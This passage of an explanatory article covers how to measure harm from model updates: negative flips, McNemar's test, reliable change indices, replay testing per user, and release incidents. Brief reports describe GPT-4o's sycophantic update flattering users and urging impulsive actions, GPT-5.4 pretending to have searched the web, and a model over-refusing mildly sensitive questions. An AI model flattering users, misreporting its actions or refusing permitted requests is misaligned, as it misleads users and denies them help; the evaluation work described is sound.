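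The flip rate also depends on the definition of success. Questions in another benchmark, HotpotQA, require facts from several passages. E5 failed on 2.4% of the questions where BM25 succeeded when success required one relevant passage in the top ten, and on 12.3% when it required all of them.

An update can also cause new failures on inputs that the test set does not contain. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) takes cases that both versions classify correctly and alters them in ways that should not affect the answer, such as inserting spaces. In one test, retraining raised a small text classifier's accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of altered inputs on which it kept its answer fell from 69% to 45%, across 7,513 cases. A two-by-two table of the original inputs would count all of these cases as correct before and after the update.

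### McNemar's test

In 1947, the statistician Quinn McNemar published a test of whether gains and losses differ by more than chance would produce. If an update leaves the underlying accuracy unchanged, each changed case is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 80)² / 140 = 2.86

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 9% of the time, so p is about 0.09. By the usual standard of 0.05, the evaluator can't rule out that the update made no difference to accuracy.

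When few cases change, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. In an example with 20 cases, *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) counts eight fixes and one break. Nine coin tosses give a split at least that uneven 3.9% of the time.

The test uses only the cases that changed, so the 860 others in the main example have no effect on the result. This makes it more sensitive than a test that treats the two accuracy scores as independent, which would give a p of about 0.25 for the same data. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided version to check whether a model got worse after it was made cheaper to run. They stored some of the internal values of Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, at lower precision. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 points across several benchmarks, but the test gave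 a p of about 0.00002. They recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, because these take compute without helping to detect a decline.

McNemar's test does not measure how many cases an update breaks. If an update loses 120 cases and gains 120, p is 1, even though 15% of the 800 formerly correct cases now fail. If it loses 5 and gains 25, accuracy rises by the same two points as in the main example, but p is about 0.0003. The test also counts all losses equally, however serious.

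### Why one run per version misleads

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that two outputs can differ simply because a language model's answers vary at random. Suppose a case has a 50% success rate under both versions. One run of each will show a negative flip, where the old version succeeds and the new one fails, 25% of the time, although nothing has changed. If an update lowers another case's success rate from 90% to 60%, one run of each will show a negative flip only 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4), and both runs will succeed 54% of the time.

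Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all of this variation. Kübler and colleagues cite work on reasoning models in which accuracy varied by up to 9% under changes that should have had no effect. They criticize an earlier proposal to judge compressed models by their flips, because flips also occur in unchanged models.

Their criticism applies to raw counts, which an evaluator can correct by running each version twice and subtracting the noise, as with reworded questions. Suppose two runs of the old version differ on 9% of cases, and two runs of the new version differ on 7%. The noise floor is the average, 8%, so the update accounts for six percentage points of the 14% churn. Random flips add about equally to gains and losses, so they don't bias McNemar's test, though they make a real change harder to detect.

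Two runs per version are enough to estimate the total effect of an update, but identifying the cases that changed takes more runs of each case.

### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem when a patient's questionnaire score changes during therapy, because the change may be measurement error. In 1991, Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax described what became the standard way to decide, the Reliable Change Index. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applies it to language models, with benchmark questions in place of patients:

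1. Run each version several times on every question, and record the share of right answers, p.
2. Estimate each version's reliability, r. Split its runs into two random halves, correlate the question scores from the two halves, and correct for each half having fewer runs. Repeat with many random splits and take the median. A reliability of 1 means that the scores contain no random error.
3. Calculate each version's standard error of measurement, where SD is the standard deviation of its scores across questions:

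SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

4. Combine the two errors into the standard error of the difference:

S_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²)

5. Divide each question's change by that error:

RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff

A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. If errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every question, a question on which the two versions perform equally well will cross one of these limits 5% of the time.

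The fourth step matters because both scores contain error. According to *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)* (2025), the original formula lacked a factor of √2, which Christensen and Mendoza added in 1986. Without it, about 17% of unchanged cases would count as changed.

Cacioli's main comparison was between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, with ten runs per question. Their reliabilities were 0.988 and 0.996, and their standard errors were 0.045 and 0.031. The standard error of the difference was therefore 0.055, and a question's score had to change by more than 0.107 for the change to count as reliable. Scores from ten runs move in steps of 0.1, so the smallest reliable change was two answers out of ten.

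That threshold is too low for some questions. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores over ten runs each will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time. The threshold is too low for these questions because the formula uses one average error for all questions. Many benchmark questions are answered correctly every time or incorrectly every time, so they have almost no random error and pull the average down. Adding easy questions to a benchmark would therefore make uncertain questions more likely to count as changed.

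Cacioli acknowledges that error varies between questions, and reports finding even more change when error was estimated separately by difficulty. A stricter option is to compare the ten old and ten new results for each question with Fisher's exact test, using only that question's results. A change from two right answers to seven would then not be significant at the 0.05 level, but a change from two to eight would be. An evaluator who tests thousands of questions this way should still expect some false positives.

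### What changed between two Qwen models

Cacioli used 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, with 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, from 44.9% to 47.7%:

| Result for the question | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably improved | 306 | 15.3% |
| No reliable change | 1,440 | 72.0% |
| Reliably worse | 254 | 12.7% |

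Churn was 28%, ten times the gain in accuracy. The low threshold cannot explain most of this churn. Among the questions that changed, the median change in success rate was 0.90, from almost always wrong to almost always right or the reverse. About 84% of them changed by at least 0.4. A question with a constant 50% success rate would change that much only about 12% of the time. In law, more questions got worse than improved, while the other three subjects had net gains.

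Cacioli turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so someone who uses that mode might see different losses. The study also does not establish whether larger models show the same pattern.

A second comparison, between the 8B versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, is harder to interpret because the paper gives two counts of changed questions. It reports 426 among all 2,000 questions, but 591 among the 952 that remained after Cacioli excluded those at the floor or ceiling for both versions. These counts conflict, because excluding questions cannot increase the count. The paper also reports that 56.4% of the remaining questions, or about 537, changed by at least 0.2, and its threshold should flag all of them. The count of 426 therefore looks too low, though neither count fits exactly. For Qwen, both counts are 560.

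The paper also misdescribes one of its error rates. For the Llama models, Cacioli compared the index with a single run of each version at temperature zero. The single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, and the index found no reliable change in 83 of them. The abstract describes this as falsely flagging 25% of unchanged questions, but 25% is the share of flagged questions that were unchanged. By the index, 1,572 questions were unchanged, so the single runs falsely flagged about 5% of them. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 changed questions, or 42%. All these figures depend on the doubtful lower count.

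Finally, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many changes chance would produce. Qwen's 306 improvements exceeded the resulting 95% cut-off of 299, but its 254 deteriorations did not. This probably does not show that the deteriorations were noise, because each shuffle seems to have swapped all ten results for a question together. Such a swap turns a gain into an equally large loss, so the total stays at 560 changes. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the 95% cut-off would be about 299, which matches the paper's figure.

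If so, the shuffle tests only whether gains outnumber losses, as McNemar's test does. It cannot show whether results on individual questions changed at all. For Llama, the paper's cut-off of 229 matches the one for 426 coin tosses, but the paper applies it to the gains and losses from the count of 591 and finds both unusually high. Both cannot be unusually high under this kind of shuffle, because more gains always mean fewer losses. To test for change itself, an evaluator could shuffle individual answers between versions within each question, or apply the index to two batches of runs from the same version.

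### Predicting which cases will flip

An operator who knows that an update breaks some cases would like to recognize them as requests arrive. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict negative flips in five updates of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, the new versions lost between 24.7% and 29.3% of the questions that the old ones had answered correctly. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, the losses ranged from 5.2% to 55.2%. The highest was for a Mistral update that raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. (Each version answered only once, so some flips may reflect unstable answers.)

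They scored each warning signal by how well it separated negative flips from other cases, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence from the new model worked well among questions that the old version had answered correctly, scoring 0.82 to 0.85. But an operator usually doesn't know which live requests the old version would get right. Across all questions, the signal scored 0.59 to 0.63, probably because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong.

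Comparing the two versions' answers has a similar limit, because a disagreement does not show which version is right. If the old version was right, any different multiple-choice answer is a negative flip. On those questions, a measure of how far the two versions' answer probabilities differ identified flips almost perfectly. Its score fell to between 0.67 and 0.77 when all questions were included because of this limit.

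For code and harder mathematics, a useful signal was how much less probability the old version assigned to the new version's answer than the new version did. On one update, this signal scored 0.76 over a full set of programming problems. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely helped.

Sheng and Lu also simulated a system that sends the riskiest 10% of requests to the old version:

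| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired using the difference between versions | Change in accuracy | Flips repaired using confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | −0.3 points | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 0.0 points | 15.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | +1.8 points | 0.0% |

Choosing requests at random would repair about 10% of flips. Even so, accuracy clearly improved in only one of the three cases, because the old version also gave wrong answers to some requests that the new one would have answered correctly. That improvement came from repairing 5 of 17 flips, and Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results. The operator would also have to keep both versions running. The signals may be more useful for choosing which answers a person should check, because a poor choice there wastes some time but does not replace a right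 answer with a wrong one.

### Certifying an update with few labels

An operator can often rule out a large drop in accuracy without grading many answers. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, starts from the fact that if two versions give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong. The difference in accuracy therefore comes entirely from cases where they disagree:

drop in accuracy ≤ share of cases where the versions disagree

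If the two model versions disagree on fewer than 1% of requests, accuracy cannot have fallen by more than one percentage point, and the operator needs no labels to know this. If they disagree more often, the operator labels a random sample of the disagreements.

For example, suppose two versions answer 10,000 requests and disagree on 400. The operator labels 200 of these. Only the old version is right in 70, only the new version in 50, and neither in the other 80. Each labelled case stands for two disagreements, so the estimated drop in accuracy is:

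2 × (70 − 50) / 10,000 = 0.4 points

The method puts an interval around this estimate that stays valid however often the operator checks it. The operator approves the update once the whole interval is below the permitted drop, or raises an alarm once the whole interval is above zero. The decision to label a case must not depend on whether the answers were right, so labelling cases because users complained about them would bias the estimate.

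Balachandran tested the method on hundreds of updates to classifiers, including language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When accuracy was allowed to drop by one point, 56% of the acceptable updates needed no labels. Acceptable updates with more disagreement between the two versions needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when all requests were treated alike. In the main tests, the method raised an alarm for 98.6% of updates that lowered accuracy by at least two points, with no false alarms. It does not yet cover open-ended text graded by a judge, where two different answers can be equally good and similar answers can get different grades.

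The certificate limits only the average loss, so an operator could certify the update that lost 60 cases and gained 80. An approval without labels also limits negative flips. Every negative flip is a disagreement, so if the versions disagree on fewer than 1% of requests, fewer than 1% can be negative flips. An approval based on labels gives no such limit, but the operator can use the same labels to estimate the number of negative flips. In the example above, only the old version was right in 70 of the 200 labelled cases, which implies about 140 negative flips in 10,000 requests.

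Balachandran also shows how to control the risk of a false approval over a long series of updates. Even when every approval is correct, small losses can add up, since ten updates that each lower accuracy by just under one point can together lower it by almost ten. An operator can catch this cumulative loss by occasionally comparing the current version with a much older one.

### Training a new version to keep old successes

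Researchers have also tried to prevent losses. In 2016, Milani Fard and colleagues studied churn between successive models. In 2021, Sijie Yan and colleagues introduced the term "negative flip" for image classifiers, and Yuqing Xie and colleagues applied it to language tasks. Both groups reduced flips by training the new model partly to imitate the old one, or by combining several models. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses image classifiers that must learn new categories. Its method preserves the margins by which the model scores the correct old category above the others, so small shifts are less likely to change the model's answer.

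Echterhoff and colleagues extended this work to language models that developers adapt to a task by training a small set of added weights. Their method trains these weights further, with the model learning from the ordinary new version where it predicts the next word correctly and from the old version where it doesn't. When they updated Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the method reduced negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1% of all cases and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%.

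Part of that reduction came from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to fail on cases the old model got right. But errors fell by only about 24%, while negative flips fell by 41%, so the training also made the remaining errors less likely to occur on those cases.

The method helped less when the new version was much stronger. On school mathematics problems, updating from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 raised accuracy from 3.4% to 30.0%. Compatibility training then lowered accuracy to 27.0% and reduced negative flips by only 2%. Echterhoff and colleagues question whether compatibility is worth a loss of accuracy when the old model is this weak.

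Training a model on human preferences can also cause negative flips. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learns to refuse dangerous questions and then also refuses mildly sensitive ones that it used to answer well. The paper counts a negative flip whenever a judge prefers the old model's response. With one training method and a general set of requests, GPT-4 Turbo as judge found flips in 39.9% of cases. Adding a penalty for moving away from the old model in cases where the old model did better reduced this to 31.9%. These rates don't show how many abilities the model lost, because a judge would also prefer one of two responses from the same model much of the time. Comparing the old model with itself would show how much of the 39.9% is noise.

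### Whether churn is a fair price for a net gain

Often, some losses are unavoidable, and an update that fixes more cases than it breaks is still an improvement. If every loss ruled out an update, developers could almost never release one, and the old version's errors would remain.

The reply treats a gain and a loss as equally important. A loss may cost more, because people have built software and habits around the answers that worked, whereas they already know to avoid or check the old failures. The gains may also go to different people. Dividing the number of gains by the number of losses shows how much more a loss can cost before the update does more harm than good:

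| Update | Gained | Lost | Gains per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80 | 60 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, MMLU-Pro (Cacioli) | 306 | 254 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, MMLU-Pro (Sheng and Lu) | about 428 | 365 | 1.2 |
| BM25 to E5, financial questions (Irankhah and Arif) | 165 | 38 | 4.3 |
| BM25 to E5, Natural Questions (Irankhah and Arif) | 1,422 | 63 | 22.6 |

The Qwen update is worthwhile only if each loss counts for less than about 1.2 gains. The change of search method on Natural Questions would be worthwhile even if each loss counted for 20 gains. Random flips pull the ratio of gains to losses towards 1, so an evaluator should estimate how many flips are random before rejecting an update for a low ratio.

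Preventing losses can also do more harm than good. On Natural Questions, Irankhah and Arif combined BM25's ranking with that of BGE, another newer method, while still returning ten passages. This reduced the number of lost questions from 97 to 23, but also the number gained from 1,274 to 896. Avoiding 74 losses therefore meant giving up 378 gains, which makes sense only if a loss is more than five times as bad as a gain is good.

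But a model can sometimes be improved with less churn. On HotpotQA, alternating passages from BM25 and the newer method reduced the losses and increased the net gain for all three newer methods. Compatibility training did the same for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Developers can't know that the losses were necessary without trying such alternatives.

Developers can also limit the share of formerly correct cases that an update may get wrong, then look for the most accurate version within that limit. Xie and colleagues framed updates this way, and *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does the same when teaching a model to decline unanswerable questions, limiting how many correct answers it may lose. With a limit of 5%, a company would reject the update in the worked example, which loses 7.5%, despite its higher accuracy. The company should set the limit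 above the noise floor, or it might reject a version identical to the old one.

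## Testing an update for each user

If an update breaks 60 tasks, it matters whether those tasks belong to 60 people or to three. An evaluator can find out which by treating each user as a case. In this section, an update harms a user if the system's success rate on that user's tasks falls by more than an amount the evaluator chose beforehand.

### How a few users' losses disappear in the average

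Suppose a company has 10,000 users who each send the same number of requests. An update lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points for 500 of them and changes nothing for the rest. The average falls by 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. An evaluator who tests the two versions on separate samples of requests would need about 25,000 requests per version to reliably detect a fall from 80% to 79%. If the other 9,500 users each gain just over one point, the average doesn't fall.

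The drop in the average is even smaller if the harmed users send few requests. If those 500 people account for 1% of all requests, the average over requests falls by only 0.2 points.

Availability figures on public status pages can also hide differences between users. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice about a possible fault, warns that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and error types, and that individual customers' availability may differ.

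### Why an A/B test cannot count the harmed users

Companies often try out an update in an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to the old or the new version. The difference between the two groups' results estimates the average effect of the update. But each user gets only one version, so nobody learns how the same person would have fared with the other.

Suppose the result for each user is whether the system solved that user's problem. It did so for 80% of users with the old version and 82% with the new one. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out what such results imply about the share of people whom a change harms. Let h be the share of users who would succeed with the old version and fail with the new one. The two success rates then determine all the other shares:

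| | Would succeed with new | Would fail with new | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would succeed with old | 80% − h | h | 80% |
| Would fail with old | 2% + h | 18% − h | 20% |
| Total | 82% | 18% | 100% |

No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 18%. At one extreme, the update helps 2% of users and harms nobody. At the other, it helps 20% and harms 18%. The A/B test gives the same result in both situations. For any success rates p₀ (old) and p₁ (new):

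max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

The lower bound holds because the success rate can fall only if the update harms some users. The upper bound holds because every harmed user would succeed with the old version and fail with the new one, so the harmed users can't outnumber either of those groups.

Testing more users does not narrow this range. Kallus proves that an A/B test can determine h only if, within every group of users who look alike in the data, at least one of the two versions would give everyone the same result, which is almost never the case.

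Information about users can still help. The evaluator computes the bounds within each group of similar users and then averages them, weighting each group by its size:

| Users | Share of users | Old version | New version | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With routine requests | 80% | 95% | 98% | 0% to 2% |
| With unusual requests | 20% | 20% | 18% | 2% to 20% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 82% | 0.4% to 5.6% |

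The range is much narrower here because the type of request nearly predicts the result. Splitting users by a feature unrelated to success would leave the range at 0 to 18%.

Comparing each user's results before and after the update doesn't solve the problem either, because the two versions are used on different tasks. Someone who starts a harder project in the week of the update will see more failures even if the new version is just as good.

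### Replaying a user's own tasks

A replay runs both versions on tasks that a user has already given to the old one, so the evaluator can count each user's negative flips directly. In the previous section's worked example, which had the same two success rates, the negative flip rate could have been anywhere from 0 to 18%, and paired results showed that it was exactly 6%. Some uncertainty remains because answers vary at random and future tasks may differ from past ones.

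Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay at OpenAI. They cut off past ChatGPT conversations after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. They measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared these rates with the rates after release. In all, they analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

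For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, cover only some of these kinds. On the kinds they cover, replay was right 92% of the time and the usual prompts were right 54% of the time. But replay also made large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

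Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, compared the result with its real record, and found that most of the largest errors arose because the replay did not reproduce the real service closely enough. Someone testing an update can make the same check with the old version. If the old version's replayed success rate differs clearly from its recorded one, the replay isn't a reliable test of the new version. The study reports only rates over all users, so it supports replay as a method but doesn't show that replay can predict which users an update will harm.

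Agents are harder to replay because they change files and call outside services. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock replay", in which the new model receives the tool outputs that the old one received. Software then compares the two models' observations, inferences and final verdicts. The paper suggests running the replay on a batch of 50 real investigations, with no calls to live systems.

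Recorded tool outputs no longer apply once the new model takes a different step from the original run. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the missing outputs. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services. Another model tried to tell the real runs from the simulated ones. When the simulator had all these aids, the second model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. When the simulator had none of them, the rate was only 11.6%.

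### A procedure for per-user testing

1. Collect a set of past tasks from each user or business customer who consents. For the others, write synthetic tasks that resemble their work.
2. Save each task's starting state, including files, instructions and tool outputs. Keep any finished solution out of the system's reach.
3. Decide what counts as harm and what will stop the release. For example, a company might define harm as a loss of ten points and stop the release if it estimates that more than 1% of users are harmed.
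4. Replay the old version and check its results against the record.
5. Run both versions through the complete product, at least twice per task, and grade all results by the same rule.
6. Calculate the change for each user. Pool users who have few tasks, and correct for the number of users tested.
7. Release the update in stages, with the old version ready to return.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that software teams replay their own tasks for every release, run each case more than once, and record the release rule in advance. It also advises treating a case as new whenever its request, starting files, tools or grading changes. The paper's evidence supports repeated trials, but the paper does not test whether a team's own task set predicts how reliable a release will be in production.

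### What 20 tasks can show about one user

Suppose a user has 20 tasks and both versions succeed 80% of the time. If the two versions' results are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.126

The standard error is about 13 points, so the 95% margin is about 25 points either way. A user's score could fall by 20 points without the test showing a clear change. Detecting a 20-point loss four times out of five would take about 80 tasks, and a 10-point loss about 290.

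Pairing the results by task reduces the standard error when both versions tend to succeed on the same tasks. With the 14% churn from the previous section's example, the standard error falls to about 8 points. Repeating each task also helps, but it only reduces random variation between runs and doesn't make 20 tasks more representative of everything the user does.

A second problem is that when many users are tested, most of the flags can be false. In the example of 10,000 users, 500 lose 20 points. If the evaluator flags everyone for whom the new version solves at least five fewer tasks out of 20, and results are independent, it flags about 215 of the harmed users and about 360 of the others.

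A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of users. It would flag only people who lost at least 12 tasks out of 20, which would find about two of the 500. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false flags. The evaluator sorts the users' p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that satisfies:

p-value ≤ (rank / number of users) × permitted share of false flags

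The method flags every user up to that rank. With a permitted share of 20%, it would flag about 32 users in this example, about 28 of whom really lost 20 points. That list is useful to a support team but misses about 94% of the harmed users.

### Pooling users

An evaluator can often show that an update harms some users without being able to name them. In the example, the users' measured changes have a standard deviation of about 13.5 points. If the evaluator shuffles the tasks among users, keeping each task's two results together, the figure drops to about 12.8 points. With 10,000 users, chance moves it by only about 0.1 points, so the gap is strong evidence that the update affects some users differently from others. (The gap could also come from users who gain unusually much, so the evaluator should look at both ends of the distribution.)

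Pooling also improves the estimate for each user. The usual method, shrinkage, moves each user's measured change towards the average change, and moves it further when the measurement is noisier. For a user whose measured result was 40 points worse, the estimated loss would be only about 5 points.

That estimate is misleading here because simple shrinkage assumes that true changes are spread smoothly around the average, whereas in the example most users lose nothing and a few lose a lot. An evaluator who models these two groups, with the sizes given above, would conclude that this user has about a 72% chance of being in the harmed group and an expected loss of about 14 points. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the group sizes from the data. If an update might cause a few users large losses, the pooling method needs to allow for that, or it will hide those losses as the average did.

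Pooling is simpler when users share a likely cause of harm. Fifty employees of one business customer with 20 tasks each supply 1,000 results. If the results are independent, the standard error for that customer falls to about 1.8 points. The pooled estimate is useful for the customer as a whole, even though 20 tasks are too few to give a useful estimate for any one employee.

### Releasing in stages

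*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running an offline test, then releasing the change to 5–10% of traffic. The team watches errors, delays and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours and rolls the change back if the results get worse.

Releasing an update in stages limits how many people a bad update reaches, but the harm to a few users is still diluted in the average. A first stage with 500 of the 10,000 users would contain about 25 harmed users, and the average would still fall by only one point, measured from far fewer users. The company therefore also needs to look at individual signals, such as detailed complaints or users whose results fall well below what their replay predicted.

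Two days can also be too short, as the Claude Code faults described below show. If a replay predicts harm for only a few customers, the company can keep those customers on the old version while it looks for the cause.

### Privacy limits the test

To test an update for each user, a company must keep people's past tasks and know which tasks belong to the same person. Privacy rules often prevent this to protect users. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their chats to improve its models. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Software also removed identifiers linked to accounts, including the information needed to group the results by user.

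A business customer can avoid part of this problem by running the replay on its own computers and sending the developer only the counts. Developers can also use public or synthetic tasks, though the results are somewhat less accurate. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they replayed recent private conversations.

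People who consent may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 40% of users consent, and replay shows that the update harms 3% of them. For the other 60%, the company has only an A/B test, with success rates of 80% without the update and 82% with it, so the harmed share among them could be anywhere from 0% to 18%. For all users together, the share lies between 0.4 × 3% = 1.2% and 1.2% + 0.6 × 18% = 12%. A company that reported 3% for everyone would be assuming that the update harms the same share of both groups.

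### Three incidents

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Over the following weekend, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday, April 28.

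In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic intermittently lowered the quality of several Claude models. The first began on August 5, sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A later change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The second bug corrupted some output of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, for example by inserting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler fault that affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

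Anthropic's postmortem reports the routing bug's effect by user as well as by request. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the bug had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. The postmortem does not give the number of misrouted messages per user, so it is unclear how many of the 30% were affected repeatedly.

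The evaluations missed the decline partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the company's explanation quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to find the bugs. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping it identify and isolate the faults.

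Claude Code declined again in March and April 2026, this time because of three changes to the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes them:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. Its evaluations had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. It reversed the change on April 7, after users said they preferred the better answers.
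- On March 26, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. The software was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and the company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It released a fix on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to write less. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the later investigation, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

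Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations and internal use did not reproduce the problems. The company says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

Some of those users did demanding work. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". One user ran something close to a per-user test. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), she audited 6,852 of her own session files and found the change in behaviour there. She had enough sessions to detect a change that was hard to see in feedback from all users.

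### Averaging failures and wrong measurements

Not all three incidents were averaging failures. In an averaging failure, the company already has evidence of the fault and would see it by sorting the results by user, server or type of task. If sorting would have shown nothing, the company measured the wrong thing or tested the wrong system.

| Fault | Would sorting the existing results have helped? | What a replay would have needed |
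|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Probably not, since the tests did not measure sycophancy | A grading rule that penalizes sycophancy |
| Claude routing bug | Possibly, if the results came from the affected servers | Runs on the live servers |
| Lower reasoning effort | Probably, since the tests had found a small loss | Each user's own hard tasks |
| Deleted reasoning | No, since the tests did not reproduce the fault | Sessions with an hour's pause, in the real product |
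| Instruction to write less | Probably not, since the first tests found no loss | A broader set of coding tasks |

OpenAI's sycophancy incident is the clearest example of measuring the wrong thing. If a user enjoys flattery, the flattering version will score higher in a replay graded by that user's approval. Testing every user separately would have given OpenAI more evidence for the wrong decision. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

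The routing bug comes closest to pure dilution. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and lost 20 points of quality, the average would fall by 0.16 points. But a pre-release test on correctly configured servers could not have found the bug, however the evaluator grouped the results. Anthropic planned more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its production systems, which address both problems.

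The faults in Claude Code show why the fifth step of the procedure uses the complete product. Anthropic's API and the models themselves were unaffected, so replaying users' tasks on the models alone would not have revealed any of the three faults. Anthropic promised, among other things, to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's instructions. It also promised gradual rollouts and a waiting period for changes that might make the tool less capable.

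### When individual predictions improve and the population estimate gets worse

Better results for individuals do not guarantee a better result for the group as a whole. This matters when researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, because they may want to predict each person's answer, the distribution of answers in the population, or both.

Suppose 50 of 100 people would answer yes to a question and 50 would answer no. With one prompt, a model predicts 60 answers correctly, and its 40 errors are split evenly between people who would say yes and people who would say no. It therefore predicts the correct total of 50 yes answers. With another prompt, it predicts 70 answers correctly, but all 30 errors are for people who would say no. It now predicts 80 yes answers, so its population estimate is 30 points too high even though its accuracy for individuals rose by 10 points.

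*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) found a milder version of this in real data. Three models predicted how 340 people had answered two questions about vaccines in a 2022 US survey. The models received each person's age, sex, education, income, party and religion. The prompts varied in style and in where they mentioned the person's party.

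Huang and Lee measured individual agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalizes large misses more heavily. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For the population, they used the Wasserstein distance, the average number of answer categories by which predictions would have to move to match the real distribution. On a three-category question about confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, a formal prompt had these effects compared with a casual one:

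| Model | Change in distance from the real distribution |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.074 (better) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.088 (better) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.038 (worse) |

Claude's kappa rose by 0.078 with the same prompt change, so its agreement with individuals improved while its fit to the population got worse. The fit worsened with all three formal wordings Huang and Lee tried.

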